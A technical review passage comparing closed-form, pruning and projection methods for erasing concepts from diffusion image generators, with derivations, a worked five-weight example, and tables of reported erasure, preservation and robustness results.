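UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), edits the key and value matrices of cross-attention. For a matrix with original weights $W_0$, it finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises the following sum, in the notation of Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*:

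$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\|W-W_0\|_F^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ is the vector of its replacement, and $c_j$ is the vector of a concept on a list to keep. The first term sends each erased concept to the output its replacement used to have. The second holds the listed concepts near their old outputs, and the third keeps the whole matrix close to the original. The sum is quadratic in $W$, so the minimum has an exact formula:

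$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top + \lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + \lambda_1\sum_j c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}$$

Only the third term protects concepts on neither list. It equals the average squared change in output over random text vectors that vary equally in every direction. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* interprets such an identity-matrix term as a stand-in for the model's large vocabulary of concepts. Real text vectors don't vary equally in every direction, so the protection is approximate.

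All three terms are penalties, and the solution is a compromise between them. Reducing the error on the erased concept can therefore increase the error on a listed concept.

### Holding the listed vectors exactly still

Two later methods replace the second penalty with a strict condition. They are SPEED, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, and Double Projections, from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. If the columns of $C$ are the listed vectors and $\Delta W = W - W_0$, both require

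$$\Delta W\,C = 0$$

This is called a null-space constraint, because it allows only changes that have no effect on the listed vectors. For one erased concept $c$, let $c_\perp$ be the part of $c$ at right angles to all the listed vectors. The solution for Double Projections can then be written as

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\|c_\perp\|_2^2}$$

A listed vector has no component along $c_\perp$, so its output doesn't change, and neither does the output of any weighted sum of listed vectors. The erased vector satisfies $c_\perp^\top c = \|c_\perp\|_2^2$, so its output becomes exactly $W_0c^*$.

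If the erased concept closely resembles the listed ones, $c_\perp$ is short, so the denominator is small and an exact edit requires a large update. When $c_\perp$ is a tenth as long as $c$, the update is ten times as large as it would be without the constraint, and unlisted concepts are likely to change more. If $c$ is a weighted sum of listed vectors, $c_\perp$ is zero and no exact edit exists.

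Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also prove that UCE's compromise can disturb a listed concept by at least a fixed fraction of the disturbance to the erased one, where the fraction depends on how much the two vectors overlap. Their proof leaves out the third term of the sum. Without that term, an erased vector outside the span of the listed ones can be mapped exactly to its replacement without changing any listed vector, so UCE would reach zero error on both. The theorem therefore applies only when the erased vector lies inside that span, where the null-space method can't erase anything. When the erased vector lies outside the span, UCE disturbs the listed vectors because of its third term.

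A long list of protected concepts leaves little room for an edit. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 coordinates, so a list with 768 independent vectors leaves none. Li, Wang and colleagues found that concepts on the list degraded as it grew, because the method then had to treat some directions as free when they weren't. SPEED therefore keeps only the concepts that the erasure would move more than average. It can erase 100 concepts in five seconds, but the concepts it drops from the list lose their exact protection.

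### What the exactness doesn't cover

The null-space guarantee covers only concepts within the span of the listed vectors, and paraphrases of a listed concept fall outside it. For example, listing "a church" covers one or a few vectors, but "the old chapel on the hill" produces others.

Even a listed concept may reach the edited layer as a slightly different vector. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased one object at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 points on average. They attribute the drop to the text encoder, which adds a vector for each word's position and then mixes the words through self-attention. In FLUX, a newer generator, they edited the embedding layer, before the position vectors are added, and the drop was 0.6 points.

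The guarantee can extend to the finished picture, but only if every text vector of a prompt keeps its keys and values in every layer. Text enters the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only through keys and values, so the same starting noise would then give the same picture. The list of preserved vectors would have to cover the prompt's words, its opening marker and end padding, and the empty prompt used for guidance. SPEED adds constraints for vectors of this kind, including the opening marker. A list with one vector per concept doesn't cover all of them.

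### A bound on the damage from pruning

Suppose ConceptPrune deletes the weights in a set $D_i$ from row $i$ of $W_2$. Each deletion removes one term from output $i$. Over all the reference prompts and image positions at step $t$, the size of the total change is at most the sum of the sizes of the removed terms:

$$\Big\|\sum_{j\in D_i} W_2[i,j]\,H_t[:,j]\Big\|_2 \;\le\; \sum_{j\in D_i} |W_2[i,j]|\cdot\|H_t[:,j]\|_2 \;=\; \sum_{j\in D_i} S_t[i,j]$$

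The right-hand side is the sum of the reference scores of the deleted weights, which ConceptPrune has already computed.

But ConceptPrune never limits that sum. The comparison test has no margin, so a weight can pass with a reference score almost as high as its target score, and its full reference score adds to the possible damage. At a single step, the test keeps the summed reference scores below the summed target scores. Combining the masks across steps removes this guarantee, because a weight that passed at step 3 may have a higher reference score than target score at step 8.

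Pruning could easily limit the worst-case change to the reference output, for example by deleting weights in order of target score until their reference scores add up to a chosen limit. This would not always reduce the actual change. In the earlier five-weight row, deleting weights 2 and 5 has a bound of $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$, but the reference output changes by only 0.3 because the two terms partly cancel. A limit of 0.5 would allow only weight 2 to be deleted, and the reference output would change by 0.5.

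The bound also weakens with depth. It assumes that each pruned layer receives the same activations as in the intact model, but after pruning, this is true only of the first pruned layer at the first denoising step. Null-space edits avoid this problem because keys and values depend only on the text, and the text encoder is unchanged, so their guarantee holds separately at every edited layer and every step.

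Pruning does give one exact guarantee. If the hidden neurons that lost links in a row all output zero for some input, that row's output doesn't change. This guarantee needs no list of concepts. Under GEGLU, however, a neuron's output is often close to zero but rarely exactly zero.

### The same five weights under three edits

UCE and the null-space methods edit cross-attention, but their formulas work for any linear layer, so we can also apply them to the five-weight row (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.9, 0.2). This row outputs −0.3 on the target input and −0.03 on the reference input. We use the reference input as the only vector to preserve and −0.03 as the replacement output for the target.

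The smallest null-space edit changes the row to about (0.792, −0.479, 0.286, −0.913, 0.239), moving no weight by more than 0.04. Pruning changes weight 2 by 0.5. The UCE column uses $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$.

| Input | Original output | Pruned | UCE's formula | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: (1, 4, 2, 1, 6) | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Reference: (1.2, 1, 2.2, 1.5, 1) | −0.03 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
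| Unlisted: (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Unlisted, neurons 2 and 5 silent: (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Target, neurons 2 and 5 doubled: (1, 8, 2, 1, 12) | −1.10 | 0.50 | −0.54 | −0.51 |

On the two calibration inputs, the null-space edit produces exactly the outputs we specified. UCE's formula produces them with small errors, which come from its third term. Pruning changes both outputs, and the method doesn't control what the target output becomes.

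Both kinds of edit change the output on the first unlisted input, pruning by 0.30 and the null-space edit by 0.06. On the second, where neurons 2 and 5 are inactive, pruning has no effect, while both formulas change the output slightly.

In the last row, the two neurons that respond most to the concept are twice as active. Pruning gives the same output as before because it removed those neurons' links to the output. Both formulas give an output of about −0.5, far from the intended −0.03, because they redirect the exact target vector but only partly redirect an input that expresses the concept more strongly.

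### Damage measured side by side

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared ConceptPrune, UCE and Double Projections on the ten ImageNette objects and five painters, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are averages over single-concept edits.

| Measure | ConceptPrune | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object still recognised, % | 5.7 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop in accuracy on the other objects, points | 32.5 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
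| Score for the erased painter (lower is better) | 19.2 | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| Drop in score for the other painters, points | 16.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The 32.5-point drop for ConceptPrune is far larger than the drops in the other tests. The rerun in *Roots Beneath the Cut* found a drop of about 13 points, and Chavhan and colleagues' own results imply about four. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues don't report the sparsity level or cut-off they used, and a larger mask could explain much of the difference. Some of their UCE results are odd too, with 56% of the golf balls still recognisable, compared with 0.8% in the figures Chavhan and colleagues quote.

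The test also favors Double Projections, because the nine other objects used to test preservation are also the natural ones to put on its list of concepts to preserve, and ConceptPrune takes no such list. But Deng and colleagues' five-object comparison also found that UCE preserved other objects better than ConceptPrune, so the order of the methods is more credible than the size of the gap.

On FLUX, UCE left 23.9% of the erased objects recognisable and Double Projections left 1.0%. UCE lowered accuracy on the other objects by 2.2 points. (The paper's text gives that drop as 23.9, apparently confusing it with the erasure figure.)

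### Erasure that doesn't depend on the wording

UCE changes what particular text vectors do, so an attacker may get past it with a different vector for the same concept, as happened with the learned embeddings. Pruning's guarantee doesn't depend on the text, because a weight removed from $W_2$ contributes nothing whether the concept comes from an ordinary word, a learned embedding or an image supplied with the prompt.

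But the guarantee covers only the links that the calibration prompts exposed. The attacks through starting noise and image prompts suggest that the model can often still draw the concept using the remaining links.

ConceptPrune doesn't guarantee a minimum effect on the target prompts, because the terms it deletes from a layer's output can cancel one another. A null-space edit changes the layer's output by an exactly known amount, at least for the vector it erases.

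### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an erasure can work. *Guidance-based avoidance* steers generation away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. *Destruction-based removal* makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. Avoidance should be easier to undo, while destruction should do more harm to related concepts.

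Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three painters' styles. One of their probes searches for an embedding that brings the concept back. In another, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. For five of the methods, the table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

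| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embedding | Finished from step 5 | Finished from step 10 | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All five methods appear to succeed on ordinary prompts. Results from the other probes are consistent with avoidance for UCE and ESD, and with destruction for gradient ascent. The methods that best resist attempts to recover the removed concept also do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

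The half-finished pictures are weaker evidence of stored knowledge than they seem, because after ten steps the latent may already contain the outline of a church, which a model could complete using general knowledge of walls and windows. The two categories also don't separate the methods cleanly. Task Vector resisted the learned embeddings, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of *The Starry Night*, the edited model filled in the gap recognisably.

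Lu and colleagues didn't test any pruning method. Deleting weights seems likely to destroy the model's knowledge of a concept, and ConceptPrune's resistance to learned embeddings and its damage to other objects are both consistent with that. Its weakness against altered starting noise is less consistent. The test with half-finished pictures would be particularly useful, because ConceptPrune chooses weights by their activity in the first ten steps. Running the original model for those steps and the pruned model for the other 40 would show whether the remaining weights can still complete the concept.

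### Sparse edits with a formula

Novello and Tonello combine pruning with UCE's formula. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the sizes of all the weights in the edited matrix:

$$\min_W\; L_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

The new term has a corner at zero, so there is no longer a one-step solution. SPACE repeats an update 1,000 times. Each update takes a gradient step on UCE's sum, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any weight smaller than that amount to zero. This needs no backpropagation through the generator, but it isn't strictly training-free because each update follows a gradient.

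SPACE leaves 80–90% of the cross-attention weights at zero, and it erases more than UCE on SDXL. When Novello and Tonello used SPACE to erase Van Gogh, CLIP similarity on his prompts fell from 33.8 to 30.0, while UCE lowered it only to 33.6. But SPACE also lowered the similarity on Picasso's prompts from 34.1 to 27.9, a larger drop than on Van Gogh's. UCE protects listed concepts only through a penalty, and the term that SPACE adds competes with that penalty. The extra erasure may therefore come partly from general damage to painters' styles.

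The zeros would probably be less useful to an attacker than ConceptPrune's, because when most of a matrix is zero, the positions of the zeros no longer identify the weights tied to one concept.

### Editing what the model does with the text

UCE works from text vectors, which are the same throughout generation. CASE, from Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, collects activations as the picture forms, much as ConceptPrune does. For each cross-attention layer, it finds the directions that account for most of the activity on prompts with the concept, and does the same for concepts to keep. If $P_F$ and $P_R$ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, CASE multiplies the key and value matrices by

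$$E = I - P_F(I-P_R)$$

For any vector $x$ among the directions to keep, $(I-P_R)x=0$, so $Ex=x$. A direction that belongs only to the erased concept becomes zero. If the concept shares directions with those to keep, part of it remains.

The reason for using activations comes from an experiment in which Moon and colleagues used six short prompts per concept to build one set of directions from text vectors and another from activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each set. The classifier based on activations recognised about five times as many new, more varied prompts for the same concept as the one based on text vectors. This result is relevant to paraphrases, although recognising a concept in a prompt is easier than removing it.

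The exact protection holds for edits to the value matrix, but not necessarily for edits to the key matrix. The activations are weighted averages of value vectors, so multiplying the value matrix by $E$ has the intended effect on them. A kept concept's key vectors needn't lie along the same directions as its value vectors, so multiplying the key matrix by $E$ can change which words each part of the picture attends to, even for that concept.

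In the next table, lower is better for the first two pairs of columns and higher is better for the last pair. The adversarial prompts come from Ring-A-Bell. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over the concepts in the category.

| Category | Target found: UCE | Target found: CASE | Adversarial prompts: UCE | Adversarial prompts: CASE | Other concepts kept: UCE | Other concepts kept: CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
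| Painters' styles | 37.2 | 20.7 | 32.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 60.1 |
| Cartoon and film characters | 1.1 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 48.2 | 59.8 |
| Celebrities | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| Explicit content | 19.6 | 1.6 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 57.1 | 40.2 |

CASE preserves other styles, characters and celebrities better than UCE does, staying close to the unedited model's 62–66%. UCE erases characters and celebrities more completely. For explicit content, Moon and colleagues gave CASE no concepts to keep, and it erased far more than UCE but also did more damage. UCE's score of 14% for other painters conflicts with Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' finding that UCE hardly affected them. The two teams may have given UCE different lists of concepts to preserve. Moon and colleagues didn't compare CASE with ConceptPrune.

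To remove a painter, CASE runs 60 prompts from ten starting noises for ten steps each, a total of 6,000 denoising steps, compared with 2,000 for ConceptPrune's full calibration. Most of CASE's extra computation is for the concepts to keep, which ConceptPrune does not use.

### Choosing a safer direction at run time

CARE, from Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, builds on AdaVD, which subtracts from each value vector its component along the erased concept's vector $t$. That vector can also contain features shared with other concepts, such as the general look of a cartoon. CARE first adjusts the direction using $M$ kept concepts, whose value vectors form the rows of $B$:

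$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

With $t=(3,4)$ and a single kept vector $(1,0)$, full subtraction along $t$ turns the kept vector into (0.64, −0.48). With $\gamma=0.5$, the adjusted direction is $(2,8)$, and subtraction along it gives about (0.94, −0.24). As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the direction approaches $(0,1)$ and the kept vector no longer changes. The guarantee is therefore exact only in this limit, whereas the main experiments with cartoon characters used $\gamma=0.5$.

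When CARE erased Snoopy, the CLIP similarity on Snoopy prompts was 19.4, compared with 20.3 for AdaVD, and pictures of five other subjects changed less than they did with AdaVD. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, the similarity on Mickey prompts was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD and 26.6 for the unedited model. Upman and colleagues copied AdaVD's figures from AdaVD's own evaluation, so small differences mean little. CARE changes no weights, so anyone with the model can switch it off.

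### Adding the directions that attackers find

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) presents PARSE, a method meant to make a projection edit harder to bypass. PARSE takes a set of directions, removes any part they share with the kept concepts, and then removes what remains from the value vectors. It then attacks the edited model by learning an embedding that brings the concept back, and isolates the part of the resulting value vector that lies outside both the erased and the kept directions. If that part is large enough, PARSE adds it to the erased set and repeats the attack.

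PARSE leaves kept vectors unchanged in every round, but this also limits how robust the edit can become. An embedding that brings the concept back through kept directions has no remaining part to erase, so PARSE does not erase it.

Saha and colleagues define the kept set as every word in the text encoder's vocabulary outside the erased set. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the value vectors have at most 1,280 coordinates, so under this definition the kept words would very likely span every direction and leave nothing to erase. In practice, the method must use fewer words or only their main directions, so the exact protection covers only those. The edit itself is a projection, but the search for embeddings uses gradient descent.

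### The guarantees compared

| Method | What it preserves | What it erases | Permanence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | no fixed limit; summed reference scores bound the change at a layer | deleted links contribute nothing for any input | in the weights, but the zeros show where | about 40 generation runs for a style | damages other concepts; altered starting noise brings concepts back |
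| UCE | listed vectors stay near their old outputs | target vectors move near their replacements | in the weights | seconds to about two minutes | learned embeddings bring most objects back |
| SPEED, Double Projections | listed vectors keep exact outputs at the edited layer | the target vector moves to its replacement if it is outside the listed span | in the weights | seconds | long lists leave little room to edit; real prompts give slightly different vectors |
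| SPACE | as UCE, weakened by the sparsity penalty | as UCE, with most weights at zero | in the weights | 1,000 short updates | erasing Van Gogh harmed Picasso more |
| CASE | values along the kept directions stay the same | value directions found only in the concept's activations | in the weights | about 6,000 denoising steps for a style | erases characters and celebrities less fully than UCE |
| CARE | kept values stay exact only as $\gamma$ approaches zero | the part of the concept not shared with kept ones | at run time, removable | a small calculation beforehand | weaker erasure of Mickey Mouse alongside Snoopy |
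| PARSE | values along the kept directions stay the same | target directions and those that its own attacks find | can be stored in the weights | repeated searches for embeddings | can't block an attack that uses kept directions |
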